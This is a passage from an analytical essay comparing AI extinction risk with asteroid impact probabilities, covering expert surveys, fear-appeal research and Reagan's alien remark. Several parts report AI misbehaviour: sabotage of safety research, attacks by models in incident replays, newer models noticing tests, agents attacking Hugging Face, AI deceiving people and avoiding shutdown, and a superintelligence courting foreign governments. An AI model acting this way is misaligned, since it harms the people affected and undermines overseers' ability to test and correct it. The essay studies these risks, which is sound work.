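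They don't show lasting aims either. An AI with a lasting aim would pursue it from one task to the next, even when nobody had asked it to. Sabotaging AI safety research would be one possible sign, since successful research could lead people to change the AI's goals. Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for such sabotage in four advanced models working as coding assistants and found no confirmed instances (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models included Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, which are older than Mythos 5, so the result may not hold for Mythos 5.

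Learning about a model's aims by testing it is also getting harder. In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect a general improvement in behavior or an improvement limited to situations the models identify as tests.

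## Does a 10% risk from AI mean what a 10% risk of impact means?

Tegmark's essay compares a 10% risk of an asteroid impact, which astronomers would calculate, with a 10% risk from AI, which comes from a survey of opinions. Anyone who treats these as the same kind of number will overestimate how much is known about AI and underestimate how much people can still change the outcome.

### How astronomers calculate an impact probability

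An impact probability is the calculated chance that a tracked object will hit Earth on a given date. Each telescope image shows where an asteroid was at one moment, with a small error. After a few weeks of observations, many slightly different orbits still fit the images, and the positions they predict move further apart with time. By the same rough rule as for deflection, an error of one centimetre per second in the asteroid's estimated speed would put its predicted position off by about 2,500 kilometres after eight years.

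Astronomers therefore follow many possible orbits instead of one. NASA's Sentry software spread "virtual asteroids" across the region where the real one might be, simulated their orbits around the Sun and checked whether any came near Earth. Its successor, Sentry-II, picks thousands of random points from the whole region. In the simplest version of the method, the impact probability is the share of virtual asteroids that hit Earth. If 1,300 out of 100,000 hit, the probability is 1.3%.

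Suppose that on the date of the possible impact the asteroid could be anywhere in a region of 100 equal parts, all equally likely, and that Earth covers one of them. The chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shrink the region to 32 parts and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or about 3%. If they shrink the region so far that Earth is outside it, the chance drops to zero.

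The risk can rise to 3% without anyone having made a mistake or the asteroid having changed course. Of 100 asteroids that each start at 1%, about 68 would drop to zero at the second step and 32 would rise to 3%. One of those 32 would hit. Most rises like this therefore end in a miss, even though each figure was correct given what astronomers knew at the time.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a local area but far too small to threaten humanity.

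On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observatories and space agencies, put the chance of impact at 1.3% in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). This warning, the network's first of its kind, went to the group of space agencies that plans deflection missions and to the United Nations, which was to pass it on to member states. Officials had already set the threshold for a warning at 1%, so they didn't have to debate whether 1.3% was worth mentioning. IAWN's summary of a meeting in February 2025 gives a second threshold of 10%, for planning on the ground. An asteroid like the one in Tegmark's essay would have reached both thresholds.

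The estimated chance of impact kept rising until 18 February, when it peaked at 3.1%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). This was the highest chance NASA had ever given for an object of that size or larger. ESA put it at 2.8% that day and explained that a rise was expected because Earth took up a larger fraction of the region where the asteroid might pass as that region shrank. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the figure. After another night, NASA's estimate was down to 0.28%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave 0.004% on 24 February. The estimates fell before any space agency had to decide whether to launch a deflection mission.

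The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that the new observations had ruled out a lunar impact too. The asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) adds that it won't hit Earth in the next 100 years.

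### "Half of AI researchers"

Tegmark's figure for AI comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Katja Grace's team wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least some questions. In one question, the team asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it 0%.

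Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. "Half" is a fair rounding of 48%, but the figure describes only the researchers who replied. They were assuming that machines would surpass human workers, and their estimates had no deadline. They were estimating the chance of an extremely bad outcome, with extinction only as an example, so some of them may have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. Tegmark could also have written, just as accurately, that half of them put the chance at 5% or less.

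The low response rate would matter most if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that such a bias can't explain the median. The invitation to the 2023 survey didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good defence of the 5%, though we still know little about the people who didn't reply.

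*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger survey from autumn 2023, covering researchers who had published in six venues. It had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. On the question Tegmark had cited, the median was still 5%, but the mean had fallen to 9% and the share giving at least 10% to 38%. Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, so "half" is accurate for one version of the question.

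That version asked about extinction or disempowerment *because people were unable to control AI*. Its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the question about such an outcome from AI advances of any kind. The 10% figure should not be the higher one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster. The 2022 survey had the same gap, and AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, since different people had answered each question. But the gap appeared again in 2023, when 661 people answered one question and 1,321 the other, so noise is a poor explanation. More likely, a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine and therefore makes it seem more probable.

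### Newer surveys

Surveys published in 2026 give very different impressions because their questions differ. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. This doesn't contradict Grace's median, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But it is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers feel the way astronomers would about an approaching asteroid.

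In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They think 18 of the 24 are more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a large cyberattack could count because of its financial losses even if it killed nobody.

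The choice of respondents matters as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of Grace's question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. They had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and the question was about unimpeded AI progress.

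Language models agree with one another much more closely than the 1,321 researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they probably learned the 10% figure from the same published surveys and articles.

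### Calculation and judgement

When the estimated risk of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was at its highest, NASA's and ESA's figures differed by 0.3 percentage points. Both agencies used the same observations and the same laws of motion, so a large gap would have meant that one of them had made an error. Real astronomers would hardly ever be as divided as the ones Tegmark imagines. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of hitting Earth and a quarter gave it no chance, the first step would be to check their calculations.

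AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, whether it would resist control and whether people would notice in time. They can't settle these disagreements by checking a calculation, because no known laws predict the answers the way the laws of motion predict an asteroid's path. Two researchers can study the same model and reasonably draw opposite conclusions about its successors.

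Astronomers can also test their methods by predicting the positions of thousands of asteroids and then observing them. Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction this way, and the researchers' forecasts about AI progress have been unsteady. Their combined forecast in 2022 gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey the date was 2047. Because their forecast about their own field moved thirteen years in little more than a year, there is reason to distrust their figures for extinction too. The change doesn't show whether those figures are too high or too low, since faster progress might bring the danger sooner without making people more likely to lose control.

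### A risk that depends on what people build

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls the "probability of doom" badly misleading because what happens depends on choices people can still make, some of which would make disaster almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He became frustrated when he heard people at AI companies use the term as if their own decisions had no effect on the probability. He still thinks people should take the danger very seriously.

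A single figure can hide how much someone thinks governments can reduce the risk. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of extinction is 1% if governments impose strict safety rules and 19% if they don't, and that each is equally likely. Her overall figure is 10%. Ben thinks the chance is 10% whatever governments do. They would give the same answer in a survey, but Ana has a strong reason to campaign for the rules and Ben has none.

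An impact probability is conditional too, since it assumes that nobody deflects the asteroid. That condition is easy to state because an asteroid keeps coming if people do nothing. With AI, "doing nothing" could mean that governments don't regulate it or that companies don't build it, which would have opposite effects. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates by current and former researchers at AI companies, and they differ on this point. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could be far more hopeful than Irving about a world that does slow down.

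The experts in the Queensland study estimated the risks with and without pragmatic measures to reduce them. They put 18 risks above the 10% line without the measures and 5 with them. The difference is more useful to a government than either number alone, because it is an estimate of what action would achieve.

Nielsen's criticism of the single figure is therefore right, but it doesn't rule out probabilities altogether. An overall figure still makes sense for someone who has no influence over AI and only wants to know how worried to be. It makes much less sense coming from the head of an AI company, whose own decisions affect the risk.

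### How far the 10% could fall

Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that lets companies go ahead is itself guessing that the danger is small enough to accept. If nobody has a trustworthy model, the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

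How accurate the guess must be depends on its use. Let *p* again be the chance of extinction and *r* the share of that risk a measure would remove. Let *c* be the number of people who would die because of the measure, for instance because AI-designed medicines arrive later. On average, the measure saves more lives than it loses if *p* × *r* × 8 billion is greater than *c*. It breaks even when *p* = *c* ÷ (*r* × 8 billion). The values of *r* and *c* below are made up to illustrate the calculation.

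| Measure | Danger removed (*r*) | Lives lost through delay (*c*) | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests before release | 1% | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| One-year slowdown | 10% | 4 million | 0.5% |
| Twenty-year ban | 50% | 200 million | 5% |

On these numbers, the safety tests would still be worthwhile if the 10% were a thousand times too high. The slowdown would stop being worthwhile if it were more than twenty times too high, and the ban if it were more than twice too high. Using the median of 5% instead of Tegmark's 10% therefore doesn't affect the case for testing, but it greatly weakens the case for a ban. Counting future generations would lower the risk needed to justify each measure. A smaller *r* would raise it, and *r* is as much a matter of judgement as *p*.

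The response to 2024 YR4 followed similar reasoning. A 1.3% chance of damage to a city-sized area was enough to justify a warning and more telescope time, which cost little.

One finding could undermine even the case for cheap measures. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If a researcher's 5% shrank by as much, it would be about 0.000005%, well below all three thresholds. Grace doubts that it would, because someone who meant one in a million would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who haven't. Her reply is convincing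 for researchers, who are used to working with probabilities, but less reassuring about surveys of the general public.

### What would narrow the disagreement

Waiting to see what happens would do little to settle whether a 10% estimate of AI risk is right. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is roughly 1% a year, so someone who accepts the estimate is 99% sure that next year will pass safely, almost as sure as someone who thinks there is no danger. A safe year therefore gives neither of them much reason to change their mind. By contrast, one night's observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 were enough to halve its impact probability.

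Nielsen points out that strong evidence led physicists to agree that time runs more slowly for moving clocks. In the argument over AI, he sees few people change their minds about anything important, and he thinks this is often a sensible response to weak evidence on both sides. The most useful evidence would therefore come from questions that can be answered before superintelligence arrives. Researchers could study how much AI speeds up AI research, whether safety training still works as models become more capable, and whether models behave as well when they can't tell that they are being tested. Each side would need to say in advance which results would change its estimate and by how much, because otherwise both could claim any result as support.

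Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the idea may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and read about it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by teaching a random half of a group of researchers the idea and the best objections to it, then comparing the two halves' risk estimates.

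Surveys would also be more useful if they asked about extinction and disempowerment separately, set a date, and asked for one estimate with a particular safety rule and another without it. The value of the rule depends on the gap between those two estimates. Suppose one researcher answers 2% without the rule and 1% with it, and another answers 30% and 29%. They disagree enormously about the danger, but both expect the rule to reduce it by one percentage point.

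## Do images of an outside threat move people to act or to give up?

Defenders of the asteroid and alien comparisons expect a vivid threat with a deadline to make people more worried and more willing to support action. Critics expect a threat that seems uncontrollable to make people give up. Both sides think the images will frighten people, so a rise in worry can't settle the argument. The critics are right only if frightened people become less willing to support limits on AI or to act themselves.

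Whether people act or give up depends largely on efficacy, the belief that an available action would reduce a threat and that they or their group can take it. The same image could leave one person with a strong sense of efficacy and another with none. Someone who has read about NASA's DART mission may think the agency could deflect an asteroid, while someone who has just watched the comet hit Earth in *Don't Look Up* may not.

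### The closest tests of the two images

No published experiment seems to have compared an asteroid or alien wording with other wordings for AI risk. The nearest is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which its organisers call a small and scrappy poll. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. Arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates most. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised them less, including the "second species" argument, which is close to the alien comparison.

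The differences between arguments were small and noisy. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Each argument had only about 45 readers, too few for a reliable ranking. A control text, which said that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third for how compelling readers found it as an argument that AI threatens humanity.

The argument from expert opinion, with which Tegmark opens his asteroid essay, raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction the least. One reader of the results suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts', since the argument mentioned expert figures such as 5% and participants had started with an average of 24%. If so, Tegmark's 10% would reassure many people.

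Wilson tested a different analogy in a pilot study. Participants spent three minutes reading an explainer based on an example by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child faces the same problem as people awaiting aliens, since the adults are more capable and may hide what they want, but the child can choose whom to hire. After reading it, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures suggest that an analogy can raise concern without causing despair, but they don't show that it works better than a plain explanation of the same danger.

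### What frightening messages about AI do

A larger experiment tested the effect of fear directly. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an Oxford master's project that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused only on the dangers, one described promising ways to reduce them, and one started with the dangers and then turned to the remedies.

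The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction from AI the highest possible risk rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased this support slightly more than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Johanna attributes the difference partly to readers' stronger belief that regulation would work. Readers of the purely frightening and purely hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

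This is the best direct evidence against the critics, because people who read only about danger became more supportive of action. But the project used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain the results, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. None of the articles compared AI to an asteroid or to aliens. Readers who fear a technology that companies are developing may still feel able to do something about it, but they might not feel that way about a fleet in space.

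Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found one effect that fits the critics' prediction better. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles, which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons and described a ticking clock. After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for the change in confidence about testing was 37, meaning that the data fit a change 37 times better than no change.

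People who think safety tests don't work may see little point in demanding them, or they may demand something stronger, such as a pause. Hou and colleagues didn't ask which policies their readers supported. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, in the same order for every reader, so the difference between the questions may account for some of the drop.

Fear may not be what gets people to act, even if it doesn't put them off. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers suggest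 that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to AI.

Their method can only rank messages against one another, so some theme has to come last even if every message would have moved people to act. The result gives a campaigner with one leaflet a good reason to write about jobs, but it doesn't show that a leaflet about extinction would make readers give up. A danger also doesn't have to threaten one particular person to seem real. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that readers found stories about AI harming groups more vivid than stories about a single victim, and that vividness explained why the type of victim affected their concern.

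Events in 2026 may have made extinction easier to take seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August. In the first round, the organisers argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second round, the organisers instead described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

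The organisers had also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. For example, they added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may be why participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the result still suggests that evidence about AI itself matters, and the two comparisons lack it.

### Fear works better with something to do

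Health researchers have studied fear for much longer than AI researchers have. Their most widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, describes two responses to a serious threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people with high efficacy, who believe they can act effectively against the threat, try to control the danger, for example by planning to get vaccinated. People with low efficacy try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. Critics of the asteroid and alien comparisons expect something very close to this second response.

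Scholars have disagreed for decades about how often frightening messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, while supporters say that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The largest attempt to settle the matter, published by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, favours the supporters. It combined the results of 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This modest effect would put the average person who received the message ahead of about 61% of those who didn't.

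The effect was larger when the message also described an effective action people could take, but Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. Critics usually argue that it does backfire, so the finding counts against them. A weaker version of their argument, that frightening images motivate people less when they come with no remedy, fits the evidence well.

Health studies may still be too optimistic a guide to AI. Most of them concern things a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated, but people can't protect themselves from superintelligence individually. A voter who wants a pause needs millions of other voters to want one, and then needs politicians to respond. Efficacy could easily be lower for AI than for almost any threat in the health studies, and no one knows whether fear would still help if it were that low.

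Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a frightening appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. The experiments on AI recorded what people said they thought or would do, but did not measure actions such as writing to politicians.

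### When people cause the harm

The images could also affect people's concern by changing where the danger seems to come from. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found in four experiments that people judged the same harm to be worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. For example, the deaths of the same number of birds seemed worse when the cause was an oil spill than when it was natural.

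If this carries over to AI, campaigners who compare superintelligence to an asteroid make it seem less bad than if they presented it as something companies are building. The effect may be small for extinction, though, which most people already consider about as bad as anything could be. Siegrist and Sütterlin measured how bad an outcome seemed, not what people did about it, and people can be furious about an oil spill without acting.

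They treat the difference as a bias, since the birds are dead whatever the cause. That is fair if the aim is only to measure the damage, but the cause still matters for deciding what to do next.

Changing a few words, such as replacing "AI" with "companies" in a headline, may not be enough to make people think about who is responsible. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave some participants a text about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch on Netflix or buy on Amazon. In one version, the systems "make predictions" and influence what people buy, while in the other, companies use the systems to do these things. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions in how much responsibility people gave to developers or to the AI itself, or in how much they feared losing control of AI.

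The result may not apply to the asteroid comparison, which leaves out the builders much more completely. Readers of both versions presumably knew that Netflix is a company, and the texts were neutral explanations, not warnings. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a bigger change in presentation, introducing language models as companions, affected how people saw them.

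### Viewers of *Don't Look Up*

Researchers have studied the film's effect on opinions about climate change, its intended subject. For *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people in the United States in April and May 2022, a few months after the film reached Netflix. Viewers who were deeply absorbed in the story held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, whether they were Democrats or Republicans.

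Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, reported a less encouraging result from a survey with more than 2,700 responses. Democrats who watched the film became 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate and independents became 9% more supportive, but Republicans became 15% less supportive.

The two findings are compatible if most Republican viewers were annoyed by the film and only a few were absorbed in it. Neither survey can establish that the film caused the differences, because people choose what to watch, and someone who already cares about the climate is more likely to want to see a film about politicians ignoring scientists. Still, the surveys give some reason to doubt that the film made viewers fatalistic. The Republicans' reaction looks more like irritation at being mocked.

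That reaction may be less of a problem for AI, at least for now. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that worries about AI cross party lines. But the film could divide people over AI too if a campaign used it in a way that cast one party as the villains. Tegmark's use of the film also depends on viewers connecting it to AI, since the film doesn't do so itself. No study seems to have checked whether people who hear his comparison think about AI or about climate change afterward.

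A story about a solution might do more good than one about a failure, such as *Don't Look Up*, in which the president cancels the solution. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,060 people, which suggests that some stories about solving climate change may increase people's intention to act and their support for policy.

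### Expecting superintelligence while wanting limits

If believing that superintelligence is inevitable made people give up, those who expect it should be less interested in limiting it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025, found that 67% expected someone to develop "superhuman AI" and 23% expected government action or the limits of the technology to prevent it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of the same adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Since 67% and 64% add up to 131%, at least 31% must have both expected superhuman AI and wanted a pause.

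Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it | Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 15% | 79% |
| Moderate | 66% | 24% | 65% |
| Low | 54% | 31% | 48% |

People with high scores were the most likely to expect superhuman AI, and they also wanted stronger regulation. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert showed the opposite pattern, with only 59% expecting superhuman AI and 46% supporting unrestricted development. Across the two groups, expecting the technology went with wanting to limit it, which is the reverse of what the critics would predict.

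This result partly reflects how the scores were calculated, however. Respondents scored higher if they knew that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who knows those things has more reason to worry. People may also expect superintelligence because they think governments will let companies build it, rather than because they think nobody could stop it. Bryson Gillette had told respondents that Meta and OpenAI said they intended to build superhuman AI, which no asteroid comparison would mention.

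Polls from 2026 show the same appetite for limits:

- In June, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).
- In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a threat to human survival at 73% and support for independent safety standards at 86%.
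- In October, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC that AI was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- At the end of October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

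These numbers show little sign of widespread fatalism, because people who had given up would have little reason to prefer one safety policy to another. But telling a pollster that you want safety standards takes less effort than campaigning for them. In research across five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people saw technological change and AI as something that happens to them. Engagious heard similar doubts from liberals who liked the proposed rules but expected companies to flout them. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Many people seem to want the government to act but doubt that they can make it act or that it would do the job well.

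### The comparisons people choose for themselves

Hardly anyone outside the debate seems to think of AI as an asteroid or an alien fleet. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected almost 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, none of which was about asteroids or aliens. The largest groups were tools and brains, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Genies and other mystical beings made up 4%, living things that grow and might escape control 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

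A few people used images similar to the experts'. One compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, much like Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub. But every group of metaphors except thieves scored as warm on average, and over the period people increasingly described AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

The researchers had asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, a question more likely to prompt comparisons to calculators than to catastrophes. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the groups, so these may include a few asteroids. The answers also predate the incidents and warnings of 2026. Still, they show why either comparison may be hard for listeners to accept. Someone who thinks of AI as a Swiss Army knife, which does nothing until its owner picks it up, would have to start thinking of it as an alien fleet that is coming whatever anyone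 wants.

### An alien message with a vote in it

The findings can be applied to the alien message. In its usual form, it goes roughly like this:

> An advanced civilisation has sent word that it will reach Earth in 30 years. Nobody knows what it wants. Humanity must get ready.

A second version keeps the aliens and the deadline but adds a decision and the people who can take it:

> An advanced civilisation says it can reach Earth in 30 years, but only if someone here builds a landing beacon. Nobody knows what it wants. Four companies are building beacons. In March, Congress will vote on whether to stop them from switching one on until independent inspectors approve it, and your representative is undecided.

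Tannenbaum's findings predict that the second version would do more to make people act, because it offers an action that might work and that readers could help bring about. Johanna's results suggest it would also win more support for regulation, since people who thought regulation would be effective supported it more. Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", which also favours a bill about beacons over a call to get ready. If Siegrist and Sütterlin's results apply, readers would judge a disastrous landing more harshly when four companies had made it possible.

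Other findings suggest that the second version would have a smaller advantage over the first, or even do worse. The recommendation-system texts suggest that naming the four companies would achieve little without the vote, but the vote could also reassure people that someone is dealing with the problem. In Johanna's experiment, people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause, so the second version might increase support for inspections but reduce support for a pause. Both versions might do worse than a message about jobs.

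An experiment could separate these effects with four versions of the message: the usual one, one that adds only the companies, one that adds only the vote, and one that adds both. Researchers would need about 190 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Tannenbaum's average. The difference between two frightening messages is probably smaller, and if it were a third as large, they would need roughly 1,700 readers for each version. Researchers could then replace the aliens with AI, give every reader a link for writing to their representative about a real bill, and count how many used it.

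## Would a threat from outside unite rivals?

A vote in Congress could restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so any country that limits AI has to worry about the countries that don't. The asteroid and alien comparisons seem to offer a way round this problem. The argument is that the great powers would put their quarrels aside if an asteroid or an alien fleet were heading for Earth, so they should do the same over AI. The idea that an outside threat would unite rivals is much older than the debate about superintelligence. Ronald Reagan raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985.

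### Reagan's question to Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In a dinner toast on the 19th, Reagan said he had been telling the Soviet foreign minister that if people learned that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack Earth, the news would unite all the peoples of the world. The comet was passing through the inner solar system that winter. The remark appears in the US State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), an interpreter's record.

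Gorbachev described a more direct exchange in a 2009 interview. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*, the two spoke on a walk during the summit, with only their interpreters present. In the translation that NewsBusters quotes, Reagan asked whether Gorbachev would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said, "No doubt about it," and Reagan replied, "We, too." Neither leader had to give anything up to make this promise, since nobody expected to have to keep it.

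Reagan soon repeated the idea in public. That December, he told Maryland high school students that the two leaders would forget "all the little local differences" between their countries if another species threatened the world (Reagan Library, 1985). He added that he did not suppose they could wait for aliens to arrive. In September 1987, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" in the face of an alien threat. He then asked whether an alien force was not already among them (Reagan Library, 1987). He meant war, so he too replaced a danger from space with one that people create.

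In the same speech, Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan, accused it of making false statements about the US Navy in the Persian Gulf, and defended his planned missile shield. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he "took a hard line". But he also announced an agreement in principle to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, something he had proposed six years earlier. He and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and it let each side inspect the other's missile sites.

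That treaty is better evidence about AI than the conversation in Geneva, because two rivals limited weapons they had built themselves, without a threat from outside, while they argued about almost everything else. It supports the claim that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger and remain rivals. There is little evidence beyond Reagan's guess that the rivalry itself would disappear.

Rivals do not always unite against an outsider. When Hernán Cortés marched into Mexico in 1519, the people of Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards and then joined them against the Aztecs, because a powerful newcomer can be a useful ally against an old enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar worry about AI from the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that a superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments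 and promise to help them dominate the world.

### The modest version for AI

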